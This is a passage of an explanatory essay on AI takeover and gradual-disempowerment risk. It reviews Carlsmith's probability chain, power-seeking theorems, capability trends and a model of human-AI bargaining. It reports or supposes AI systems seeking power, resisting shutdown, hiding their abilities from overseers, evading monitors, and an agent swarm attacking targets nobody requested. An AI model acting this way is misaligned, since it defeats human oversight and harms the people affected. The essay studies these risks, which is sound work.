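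Shulman also doubted that the world would stay half in control for long. In his view, people with fairly well aligned AI would use it to build better aligned AI and reverse the damage, but if they had lost the ability to reverse it, they would lose nearly everything. His point is relevant to the condition that people can undo failures, because a society that can do so can survive a good deal of misbehaviour by AI.

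The essay explains how a catastrophe could happen without a sudden leap in capability, which answers part of Garfinkel's criticism. It does not predict that a catastrophe will happen, and in the same comments paulfchristiano wrote that his median outcome was people solving alignment well enough to avoid one.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated how likely such an outcome is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He considered AI systems that are highly capable, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining or losing power would affect those plans. He divided the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier premises hold. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that all six premises are true.

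| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
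| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith first reported the result as about 5%. In 2022 he revised it to more than 10%.

The chain makes it easier to see where people disagree. Someone who thinks alignment will be easy can lower the third probability, and someone who trusts society to respond can lower the fifth. Carlsmith thought society's response was fairly likely to work. By his estimates, a trillion-dollar disaster caused by power-seeking AI is about two and a half times as likely as permanent human disempowerment.

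The argument's structure deserves more trust than its exact total. The total is about 25% if the third, fourth and fifth probabilities are all 80%, but about 0.4% if they are all 20%. Reasonable people could defend either set, since nobody has frequencies to check them against. Splitting an argument into many steps can also make the total too low if people forget to assume the earlier steps when they judge a later one, or overlook other routes to the same outcome.

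### Would capable systems seek power?

Carlsmith's middle premises draw on the argument that Bales summarised, which philosophers call instrumental convergence. It applies to staying in operation as well as to gaining resources, and it has a mathematical version. Suppose an agent can either let itself be switched off or go on to any of ten other outcomes, and each of the 11 outcomes has a random value. Being switched off has only a 1 in 11 chance of being the best outcome, so for most assignments of values the best plan is to stay on. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind about optimal behaviour in certain formal environments.

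David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, is among the main critics of using such results to predict a takeover. In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), he argues that the leading theorems do not establish that AI systems are likely to disempower humanity. He also distinguishes the claim that many agents would want some power from the claim that they would pursue enough of it to disempower everyone permanently. The off-switch example shows only that an agent has a reason to stay on, which doesn't establish that it would try to conquer anyone. Developers also don't choose goals at random, and training doesn't produce perfectly optimal behaviour.

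Another philosopher, Nathaniel Sharadin, argues that whether an action promotes a goal depends on the alternatives, and that acquiring extreme power is often no better than acquiring a moderate amount. Disempowering humanity would also have drawbacks, and a system that specialises in its task may find more direct ways of doing it.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, reply that seeking power would have only small drawbacks for a system far more capable than people. They think the benefits depend on the goal. More resources always help with a goal like "maximize pleasure", which has no limit in space or time, while "have fun tonight" has a natural limit. They expect companies to have strong incentives to build systems with open-ended goals. An agent that can do many things at once may also seek power while pursuing its goal directly, much as people drink water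 to stay alive and also look after their health in less urgent ways.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also address the objection that training might give AI systems a collection of habits, each triggered by particular circumstances, rather than a single goal. They answer that a generally intelligent system would be able to plan, and that by planning it would discover that power is useful. Habits could also lead to power-seeking if training had rewarded behaviour that happened to gain resources.

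These replies keep the argument plausible, but only by granting Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's generous assumption of a system that is better than people at virtually all intellectual work and able to dominate humanity. Optimists dispute, among other things, whether developers would let a system with open-ended goals get that far. The two philosophers claim only that the argument is credible, and say that establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence. Anyone who predicts takeover therefore still has to address Thorstad's distinction. Evidence that a model resists being switched off supports the modest claim about power, but the extreme claim needs further argument.

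### No second try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, regard takeover as close to certain if anyone builds superhuman AI with anything like current methods. A central argument of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is that developers can study a system safely only while it is too weak to overpower them. The decisive test of the developers' alignment methods comes when a system is strong enough to do so, and if the methods fail then, nobody is left in a position to improve them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, because engineers can test every part on the ground but can't retrieve the probe if it fails in flight.

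More practice with weak systems wouldn't fully solve the problem, because good behaviour in tests doesn't show whether a system shares its developers' goals. A weak system that shares them will behave well, but so will one that doesn't and would gain nothing by rebelling. The two would behave differently only when rebellion could work, and developers can't safely test them in that situation. If this is right, a long record of tolerable failures does little to show that later ones will be tolerable too.

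It is less clear that there is a single decisive moment. In his 2019 exchange with Christiano, Shulman imagined a world in which AI systems had taken over the United States and China, while Japan's AI systems and robot army remained under human control. That would be an enormous disaster, but the survivors would have learned from it. If several developers approach the threshold at different times, people may also be able to learn from failed attempts and use well-behaved systems to help with defence.

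Developers can also learn a good deal before the threshold. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says studying alignment in 2023's models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are capable enough to show both how to build AI well and what can go wrong. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, believes an extra year or two of such research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. How well this answers Yudkowsky and Soares depends on how much of what researchers learn from weaker systems still holds for stronger ones.

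Christiano is between the two positions. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that no current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He describes a hope that AI systems will work out a solution while they are rapidly improving themselves. People would then have to trust the systems' research when they are least able to check it. In the same interview, Christiano adds that risk assessment and governance are probably too immature to detect when things start to go wrong (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

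### Malfunctions that alignment would not remove

Even complete success at alignment might not be enough. Stix and colleagues distinguish misalignment from what they call pure malfunction, in which a system stops working as intended even though its goals are fine. Their example is a rare string that confused GPT-3. They argue that such faults are usually unknown until they occur, so nobody can prove in advance that a system has none.

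The danger depends on where a system is deployed. Stix and colleagues say society is in a "state of vulnerability" once a system has, or could get, enough capability, resources and access to cause a loss of control if something triggers it. People might create this state by putting a capable system in charge of something critical, or the system might create it by getting around its restrictions. A malfunction or misalignment could then be the trigger. They conclude that every deployment in this state risks a loss of control, and that society is highly likely to face one eventually.

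That conclusion follows if the risk of each deployment stays roughly constant, but not if the risk falls fast enough. At a constant chance of 1 in 1,000, the probability of at least one event over 1,000 independent deployments is about 63%, and it approaches certainty as deployments continue. If the chance starts at 1 in 1,000 and halves with each later deployment, the total never exceeds 0.2%, however many deployments there are. The argument therefore depends on whether correction keeps pace with capability. Stix and colleagues think layered safeguards could hold off the event indefinitely, at least in theory, and they give no estimate of its probability.

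Pure malfunction also seems more likely to cause large accidents than a takeover. A random fault in a system that runs a power grid could kill many people. But to disempower humanity permanently, the system would have to keep defeating people's attempts to repair it, and a system that does this reliably looks more like one pursuing a goal.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the comparison to dice. He argues that the odds aren't fixed, because they depend on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Still, both Amodei and Stix and colleagues make safety depend on continuous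 effort, which has to keep up as AI becomes more capable.

### How fast capability is growing

The most widely used measure of that movement is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, usually sets the rate at 50%. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the whole period since 2019. METR later corrected its method, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, used a stricter success rate of 80% in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) and put the doubling time at 4.2 months.

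In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its test tasks couldn't reliably measure longer horizons.

Suppose people take two years to understand a new kind of failure and put a remedy in place. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it doubles six times in those two years, a 64-fold increase. A remedy designed for models that handle one-hour tasks would arrive when models handle 64-hour tasks, more than a week and a half of full-time work. The increase depends heavily on the doubling time. It is about 11-fold if the doubling time is seven months and nearly 300-fold if it is 89 days.

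The harm an AI system can do depends on the kind of task, what the system has access to and how well people can respond, as well as on task length. A model that can do 64 times as much uninterrupted work is therefore not 64 times as dangerous, and its failures are not 64 times as harmful. Longer tasks do give an agent more opportunities to go wrong before anyone looks at its work, so this trend matters for detecting failures as well as correcting them.

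Progress looks steadier on a broader measure, a capabilities index that the research institute Epoch AI compiles from many tests. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reported that the best score rose by around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Epoch AI's September 2026 update put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year, which is fast but shows no further acceleration. The index has no natural unit, so it can't show whether a given rise makes a system more dangerous.

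In his September essay, Amodei says that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. According to BetaKit, Christiano says that the AI-driven advances in mathematics in October 2026 surpassed those of the previous decade. He thinks machine learning could see similar gains, although that research is messier and needs more computing power. Rapid progress in one field doesn't establish that all fields are accelerating, but it would matter most in machine learning, because it would leave less time to correct other problems.

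### A warning about swarms

Amodei writes that in July's break-in at Hugging Face, a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, and individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success. The economic damage was minimal, but he argues that a more capable swarm with similar misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. He fears that within six to twelve months, such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers that an intruder controls. He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expects it to keep growing if AI becomes more powerful without the necessary safeguards.

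As in the worked example, the kind of failure stays the same while the harm it does grows with capability. The prediction is also easier to judge than most because he named a period, March to September 2027. But he spoke of what a swarm could do, so the absence of such an attack by then wouldn't prove him wrong. The prediction is one executive's judgement, and he gave no calculation for the dates or the damage. It also assumes that misalignment stays constant as capability grows, while Anthropic and its competitors are trying to reduce misalignment.

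Christiano has become much more pessimistic since 2019, when he expected people to avoid catastrophe. Patel reports that Christiano now gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, developers will within a year have superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. He puts the chance of an actual takeover in the coming year lower, at about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). He thinks the chance of a takeover would be something like 50% if humanity built AI as fast and as easily as it could. He has long experience of the field, but these are personal estimates of an event without precedent.

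### Whether early accidents would prompt correction

The main practical reply, which builds on Garfinkel's point about early warnings, is that each small failure gives companies and governments a reason to act before a large one. Carlsmith's fifth premise allows for this, and so does Christiano's story, in which people fix the small failures.

The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?* reports that the Hugging Face incident led other companies to review how they tested their models, and that Anthropic and Meta then discovered breaches they hadn't known about. As optimists would predict, one visible accident exposed several hidden ones. But the companies had overlooked breaches by their own models until somebody else's accident made them look. In late July more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies signed a petition for a mechanism to slow development.

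The political response was mixed. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would require developers of advanced AI to keep the technical ability to turn their models off. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed halting advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety limits. President Trump rejected new guardrails in September and criticised Amodei's call for restraint. The long delay between introducing a bill and enforcing it as law is also part of the correction lag.

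Companies can move sooner. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic postponed the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen security and alignment. It moved more than 100 employees from its capabilities teams to safety and security work and fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. It also began testing a rule that keeps each newly trained model out of research on its successor for 14 days. Amodei says no security incident caused the delay, but in September he had named the Hugging Face break-in as one of two reasons for changing his mind about the pace of development, so it plausibly contributed.

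Six weeks is about a third of a doubling if time horizons double every four months. The time could be valuable if Anthropic uses it to fix the right things, but a delay at one company doesn't slow the others. Amodei says shared limits on the pace of progress would need industry-wide coordination, and some forms of that coordination are legally difficult without government support.

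## The argument that control could be lost without any AI failing

Gradual disempowerment, unlike an accident or a takeover, doesn't have to begin with an AI system going wrong. People could lose their influence to systems that do what their users ask. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out this argument in six claims.

### Why institutions serve people

The first claim is that markets, governments and other large institutions broadly give people what they want, although nothing guarantees it. Kulveit and colleagues call this alignment, the same word researchers use for AI systems. They don't mean that institutions are just or satisfy everyone.

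Second, people keep institutions aligned in two ways. Explicit alignment comes from deliberate action, such as voting, striking, boycotting a company or choosing what to buy. Implicit alignment arises because institutions can't run without people. A café sells coffee because customers have money, which most of them have because somebody needs their work. A government that wants taxes next year has a reason to keep its taxpayers healthy and employed, whoever wins the election.

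Third, if institutions come to need less human work and thought, both kinds of alignment weaken. A strike, for example, is a deliberate act, but it works only if the employer needs the strikers.

The fourth claim is that AI systems may be better than people at doing the harmful things that institutions already reward. For example, an app that earns money by keeping people awake at night would earn more if AI made it better at keeping them awake.

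Implicit alignment is easy to overlook because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, nobody has seen a society without it. That also makes the argument hard to test. Their closest example is states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens' taxes, but even those states need human officials and soldiers.

### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labour, a share that has changed little for over a century. Most of the economy therefore consists of people making things for other people. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to work the machines couldn't do. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could be different because it may also do the work that people would otherwise move to. Someone using a calculator still has to decide which sum to do, and AI systems increasingly make that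 kind of decision too.

Competition would push firms towards AI even if their managers had doubts. A firm can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers have to pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people but not for software. Managers who insist on close human oversight lose business to rivals who don't. Expecting automation can also speed it up, because students and employers have little reason to invest in a skill that AI may soon replace. Early signs might mislead people. In one simplified projection in the paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has taken over every task.

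Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but influence a shrinking part of what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet even basic needs.

Suppose an economy grows from 100 to 1,000 units while the share that people control falls from all of it to a fifth. People then have 200 units, twice as much as before, and the growth figures look excellent, but four fifths of the economy serves other purposes. If AI companies' demand for land and energy then makes necessities five times as expensive, those 200 units buy only as much food and housing as 40 did before, leaving people poorer than they were at the start.

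### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas, customs and beliefs as variants that compete to spread. Some, such as recipes and ways of settling disputes, spread because they help the people who adopt them, while others exploit people. But every idea has so far needed people to hold and spread it, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. AI could remove that limit, because AI systems can also write, recommend and pass on ideas, and an idea that spreads between them doesn't need human believers.

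Their early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and both became training data for later models. Models from other companies could then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, but the episode suggests that a cultural pattern can spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

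Many people will welcome AI into their lives, since endlessly patient companions and tutors who are always available are hard to find elsewhere. The pace of change adds to the problem, because societies learned to recognise spam and online propaganda slowly. They would have less time to learn if AI systems could quickly test huge numbers of persuasive messages and keep the ones that worked.

Under relative disempowerment in culture, humanity's position might resemble that of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Kulveit and colleagues describe these peoples' cultures as in some ways more vibrant than ever, yet marginal within the states around them. Human art could likewise flourish while having little effect on the direction of culture as a whole. Under absolute disempowerment, culture either becomes incomprehensible to people or works against them.

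### The state

States have needed their citizens to pay taxes, to serve as soldiers and police, and to make and apply the law. Each of these needs restrains a government. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials use some discretion in applying harsh rules. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its security services. A government could do without much of this cooperation if AI systems generated most of its revenue, policed the population, and drafted and interpreted the laws.

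Governments would have ordinary reasons to adopt AI. They fear falling behind rival states, AI administration is faster, and software that stays under control doesn't take bribes or build its own power base. The result might look like good government, with less crime and better services. People would still vote and politicians would still pass laws, but politicians would rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass and what existing laws meant. Protests would be much less effective, because the state could predict them and would no longer need the protesters.

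That would be relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, the state treats people as a source of error or a security risk and removes them from its decisions.

### How each weakens the others

The fifth claim is that the links between institutions, which might let one correct another, can also spread the damage. A government can regulate a market, but companies can also use their money to influence government policy and public attitudes, as tobacco companies did for decades. Companies that profit from replacing people with AI would have similar reasons to do so.

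Attempts to fix the problem in one part of society can also move it to another. If AI takes most jobs, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on the government for their living, while the government would no longer depend on their taxes. Likewise, a government that protects people from manipulative AI content gains power over what they see. Giving voters more direct power leaves the state more exposed to AI's effects on culture.

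The sixth claim is that if institutions drift away from human interests together, people will end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive. This is the largest step in the argument and the least well supported. Relative disempowerment follows fairly directly from the earlier claims. Extinction also requires that institutions run by AI take the land and energy people need, and that people fail to stop them with the influence they have left. Kulveit and colleagues say this could plausibly happen, but they don't give a probability.

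### Measurable targets and growing dependence

The first half of Christiano's 2019 essay describes a similar outcome with a different cause. He expected machine learning to make people better at getting "what we can measure", which could lead to a "slow-rolling catastrophe". Suppose a health service tells an AI system to shorten its waiting list. The system could help doctors treat patients faster or make the list harder to join, and the measured result would be the same. The better AI becomes at hitting such targets, the more it matters that they differ from what people wanted. In this story the AI systems pursue the wrong targets. Kulveit and colleagues accept that danger but think that even with well-chosen targets, people could lose influence because they would no longer be needed.

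*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) places more weight on dependence in its account of what it calls the erosion of control. AI systems begin by writing emails and later supervise departments and run supply chains too large for anyone to manage. Each gain in speed forces competitors to use more AI to keep up. Eventually, switching the systems off would be as disruptive as switching off the power grid, and people would have lost the skills to take over. Armies would be in the same position, since an army without AI would lose to one that had it.

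Hendrycks and colleagues tell this as a story and offer little evidence that each step would follow. Their comparison with the power grid also supports a more hopeful conclusion. No modern country can do without electricity, but engineers and regulators still decide how the grid runs.

### A formal version

All these arguments assume that people lose influence when nobody needs them. Mohseni (2026) works out when this is true in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, a preprint that may not have been peer reviewed. In biology, mutualism is a relationship that benefits both partners, and Mohseni examines the hope that humans and AI will remain good partners because they need each other.

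In the model, humans and AI divide one unit of resources. Humans get a share x and the AI gets 1 − x. The human payoff is

u_H(x) = 1 − e^(−sx)

where s is the productivity of resources in human hands. Before AI, humans had all the resources and s was 1, so their payoff was about 0.63. AI raises s, which means a smaller share is enough to match the old payoff. This share, x_h, works out at 1/s.

Humans get a share x of resources. If x is at least x̄, the share needed to sustain human labour, institutions and infrastructure, the AI produces κ(1 − x), where κ is its capability. If x is lower, the AI produces only θκ(1 − x), where θ is its independence from people and ranges from 0, if it can produce nothing without them, to 1, if they add nothing. In the first theorem the AI doesn't care about humans, so it gives them resources only in return for what they contribute to production.

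The first part of Theorem 1 states that a division can leave both sides better off than they would be without each other if and only if

θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

The fraction of the AI's output that depends on people must be larger than both the share needed to keep them working and the share needed to make them as well off as before.

Without people, the AI would keep all the resources and produce κθ. With their cooperation, it produces κ(1 − x), which is more only if x is below 1 − θ. Giving people less than x̄ gains the AI nothing, and people gain only if x is above x_h. A suitable division therefore exists only if 1 − θ is greater than both x̄ and x_h. Capability κ cancels out of the AI's comparison, so a more capable AI is no worse for people in this respect unless it is also more independent.

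Mohseni illustrates the model with s = 3 and x̄ = 0.05. Humans then need a third of the resources to be as well off as before, and exchange can work only while θ is below two thirds.

| AI's independence (θ) | Upper limit on the human share | Human payoff at that limit (0.63 before AI) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Even when a good deal is possible, people may not get it. If bargaining fails, they may end up with less than they had before AI, for instance because the AI outbids them for land and energy. Suppose failure would leave them with half their old payoff. An AI with overwhelming bargaining power could then offer them a payoff of about 0.32, even with θ at 0.5.

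The second part of the theorem covers people's ability to hurt the AI. If conflict would cost the AI a fraction γ of its best possible output, with γ no larger than θ, the upper limit on the human share rises to 1 − θ + γ. With θ at 0.8 and γ at 0.2, the limit is 0.4, so people could again be better off than before. But the AI would now do better if humans didn't exist, because it could produce 0.8κ alone and produces less than 0.67κ if it leaves people more than the third they need. Mohseni doesn't count this as mutualism and expects the threat to lose its force if the AI's output grows faster than the harm people can do.

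Suppose the AI does care about people, and let α be the weight it places on the human payoff, with the rest on its own output. If the AI is fully independent and has all the bargaining power, α must exceed κ/(κ + u_H′(x_h)) for that care to be enough, where u_H′(x_h) is the marginal benefit to people at the share they need. With s = 3, the threshold is about 0.90 if κ is 10 and 0.99 if κ is 100. If s instead stays equal to κ as κ rises, the threshold remains at about 0.73. The figures depend on the units of the two payoffs, but the comparison shows that near-perfect alignment is necessary only if the AI's use for resources outgrows people's ability to benefit from theirs.

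The model leaves out a lot. Mohseni assumes that θ will rise with capability, although new kinds of human work might keep appearing. The main theorem treats humanity as one party and AI as another. The theorem also compares people's position with what it was before AI, so a deal can pass the test and still be very unfair.

More importantly, the AI in Theorem 1 has its own goals and doesn't care about people, so most researchers would call it misaligned. The theorem therefore supports the idea that people lose influence when they stop being useful, but it doesn't show that this happens when AI does as it is told. Mohseni replies that if AI remains a tool, the other party to the bargain is whoever controls it. The outcome then depends on how much those people care about everyone else.

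### Would people live on what they own?

Tom Davidson reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite direction in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He thinks the convincing versions of the argument either depend on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated in a few people. He calls the post very rough notes, written after a couple of days with the paper, but it addresses the economy, culture and the state in turn.

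Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages, but if AI systems earn none either, all income goes to whoever owns the companies, land and computers. If AI systems do earn wages, competition from cheap copies may push their pay down to the cost of the computing power they run on, and governments could tax what they earn. He also sees no competitive reason for AI systems to own anything, because a person can let an AI invest for them without supervision and still own the proceeds.

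Jan Kulveit, the paper's first author, replied in the comments on Davidson's post that owners are less secure than this suggests. He argued that investors can't easily choose the right assets while technology is transforming the economy, and that their property rights depend on a state that enforces them. Someone can also own an income in name only, just as Britain's tax office collects revenue for a king who has little say over it. Davidson asked why the state's protection would matter more than it does today. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, replied that people who can work can still earn a living if they lose their savings, while a pensioner who loses a pension may starve.

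Duvenaud also noted that most people in the United States and Canada could not legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. Such barriers would apply to AI systems too, so they give more reason to expect a few people to become very rich than to expect AI systems to do so. Davidson seems right that losing wages would not by itself disempower everyone, but it could still disempower people who own nothing.

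Mohseni calculates how differently owners and others might fare. If 5% of people control what the AI needs, they stay better off than before AI until the AI's independence, θ, passes 0.92, even if it gives human welfare no weight. For the other 95% to stay better off, the AI must give human welfare a weight of 0.81 when θ is only 0.5. The gap comes from the assumption that the 95% have less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict.

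### Who would shape culture?

Davidson expects people with money to keep their influence over culture, because producers have to supply what buyers will pay for. Davidson also expects people who choose things that are good for them to do visibly well, and others to copy them.

Kulveit objects that culture forms people's preferences. He points to anonymous social media accounts whose owners have almost no money but still influence American political debate and some of its richest participants. When Davidson replied that humans would own the AI systems that produce culture, Duvenaud answered that the owners might be shareholders in companies competing to make the most effective clickbait. There is already plenty of addictive content under human ownership, so ownership alone isn't much of a safeguard.

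The volume of AI content may matter less than Kulveit fears, however. Another commenter under Davidson's post imagined that groups friendly to humanity paid for only 1% of the AI systems producing content. What those systems produced might still be about as engaging as the rest, and people who preferred it could choose it.

### Leaders and their advisers

Davidson finds it hardest to see how the people at the top would lose power. He describes a few dominant countries and AI companies, controlled by dozens of people. If developers had solved alignment, those leaders could have truthful AI advisers, far more intelligent than they are, who would warn them if their choices were leading to disaster.

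Other critics extend this argument to owners and voters. Shareholders could ask an AI system whether a proposed change would leave them powerless, and vote it down if it would. Citizens could do the same with changes to their government. On this view, people wouldn't need to coordinate as long as each protected their own position.

Kulveit thinks this misdescribes how power already works. Presidents and chief executives spend much of their time serving the institutions they nominally lead, and receive money and status in return. He asks whom a government's AI systems would be aligned to. If they served the institution, its leaders would end up approving whatever the systems produced. If they served the president personally, the republic would be turning into a dictatorship, and officials and citizens would resist. He also imagines an adviser that confirms the danger but can't lawfully suggest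 how to overturn the arrangements causing it, and offers mental-health advice instead.

Davidson asks in return why leaders wouldn't see this coming and change the systems' goals, or why AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purpose of protecting its people. Kulveit's answer relies on institutions resisting their leaders, which they often do, but rarely when the leaders' own survival is at stake. The adviser objection works well against a loss of control that nobody would otherwise notice, but less well if people understand what is happening and would lose too much by stopping.

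### Competition

David Krueger, another co-author, illustrates that problem with two rival teams of people and AI. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B asks for the same but insists that its people stay in charge. Krueger assumes that only the more powerful team survives, and he predicts that this will be team A, whose people are no longer in control. Critics have asked why both teams couldn't survive.

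The outcome depends on whether the disadvantage of keeping humans in control compounds. If human control makes team B fall 1% further behind each week, B will be 59% of A's size after a year and about 7% after five years. If it sets B back 5% only once, B can stay at 95% of A's size indefinitely. A rule that bound both teams would remove the disadvantage. Davidson thinks such rules are feasible because few companies and countries would have to agree, but Krueger points to the current race to build AI as a sign that they cooperate badly.

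Competition among AI systems raises a similar problem. Mohseni considers systems that grow in proportion to the resources they keep. If aligned systems leave a third of their resources to people and selfish ones leave nothing, the selfish ones spread when their expected penalty is less than a third of their resources. If monitors catch half of the selfish systems and take half of what those systems hold, the expected penalty is only a quarter, so the selfish systems would gradually take over. To prevent this, developers would have to catch more of them or penalise them more heavily.

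### How much depends on misalignment

Part of the disagreement is about what alignment means. Kulveit says his argument works if alignment means that AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and resolves conflicts between those wants without doing anything egregiously bad. The argument would fail if alignment meant carrying out what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection. Davidson found the distinction useful but still disagreed, because he thinks even the first, weaker kind of alignment would make gradual disempowerment much less worrying.

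Davidson guesses that scenarios in which all humans lose power even though developers have solved technical alignment are "10X less likely" than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He gives no absolute probability. The comparison excludes cases where a gradual process disempowers most people but not all, or where AI is somewhat misaligned.

In 2024, Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, gave a far higher estimate of 50% for the chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. Neither estimate comes from a model or a record of similar events.

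Davidson also tried to make the strongest case against his own view. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies whose systems serve people imperfectly but don't seek power. In this scenario, customers prefer AI that flatters them, and handing more control to AI helps each person get ahead of others. People then adopt beliefs that justify their choices, such as the idea that AI deserves to succeed humanity. Developers stop offering systems that tell unwelcome truths. Governments can't agree to stop because none can verify that another country's AI will keep its promises.

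He found this more convincing than he had expected and compared the general idea to the half of Christiano's essay about slow failure. But he doubts that AI would stay mildly misaligned for long, because millions of AIs could work on alignment research in the meantime. If they were reasonably well aligned, they would probably make fast progress. If they sabotaged the work, the danger would be the more familiar one of power-seeking AI.

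### Handing over on purpose

Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad. People can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and he thinks well-aligned AI could do better on every count. People might then get more of what they want by letting it decide, and refusing could be a grave mistake. He compares human control over such decisions to letting a ten-year-old make them.

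This is a good reason not to count every delegated decision as a loss, provided people can still check whether AI is serving them and take decisions back if it isn't. Krueger doubts they would check carefully enough. He expects strong evidence of alignment to be very expensive even if the systems are aligned, which would give an advantage to people who deploy them without that evidence.

### Whether to wait

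An attempted takeover or coup may be unstoppable by the time anyone notices it. Davidson thinks gradual disempowerment would leave more time, so people could study it as it developed and use more powerful AI to respond. He also thinks people would have a strong reason to act if they were all about to lose everything. He would therefore leave much of the work on gradual disempowerment until later.

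Kulveit and colleagues argue that the process may weaken people's ability to correct it, because the voters and officials who would have to act are among those losing influence. Restricting AI would also mean giving up some of its benefits, and the more people gave up, the stronger their incentive to evade the restrictions would be. A country that restricted AI alone might fall behind countries that relied on it more.

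Mohseni gives further reasons to act early. An AI whose power is growing can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger, so people are likely to get better guarantees while it still needs them. A policy of stopping AI once it becomes too capable could also backfire. Even an aligned AI that expects to be stopped has a reason to hide its abilities if it would lose little by doing so and would probably succeed. People waiting for a clear warning might then not get one.

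Some preparation is possible without knowing exactly what will go wrong. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can still follow it. Nobody yet knows what level of any of these measures would mean human influence had fallen too far, and Kulveit and colleagues list this as an open research question.

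## What history shows about accidents and dependence

No society has yet depended on AI for most of its work. But people have run dangerous technologies for a long time, and Narayanan and Kapoor rely on that history when they compare AI to electricity. Kulveit and colleagues rely instead on the history of rulers who had little need of their subjects' work or money, citing states funded by oil.

### Normal accidents

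In *Accidents, Normal*, the sociologist Charles Perrow summarises a theory he developed after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. He attributes such accidents to a combination of two properties, both of which nuclear plants have. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts can affect one another in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot easily follow. The second is tight coupling, which means that there is so little slack that a failure in one part reaches the next before anyone can intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since it can find a substitute for an absent teacher. A dam is simple but tightly coupled, so engineers may understand why it is failing and still be unable to hold back the water.

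Perrow calls accidents in such systems "normal", meaning inherent in the design, even if rare. At Three Mile Island, where over half the core melted, four things failed together. The operators could easily have handled any one of them. Three had happened before, and the fourth was a fault in a newly installed safety device. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training.

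Testing is a weak defence against this kind of accident because failures can combine in so many ways. A system with 100 parts has 100 possible single failures but about 3.9 million possible combinations of four failures.

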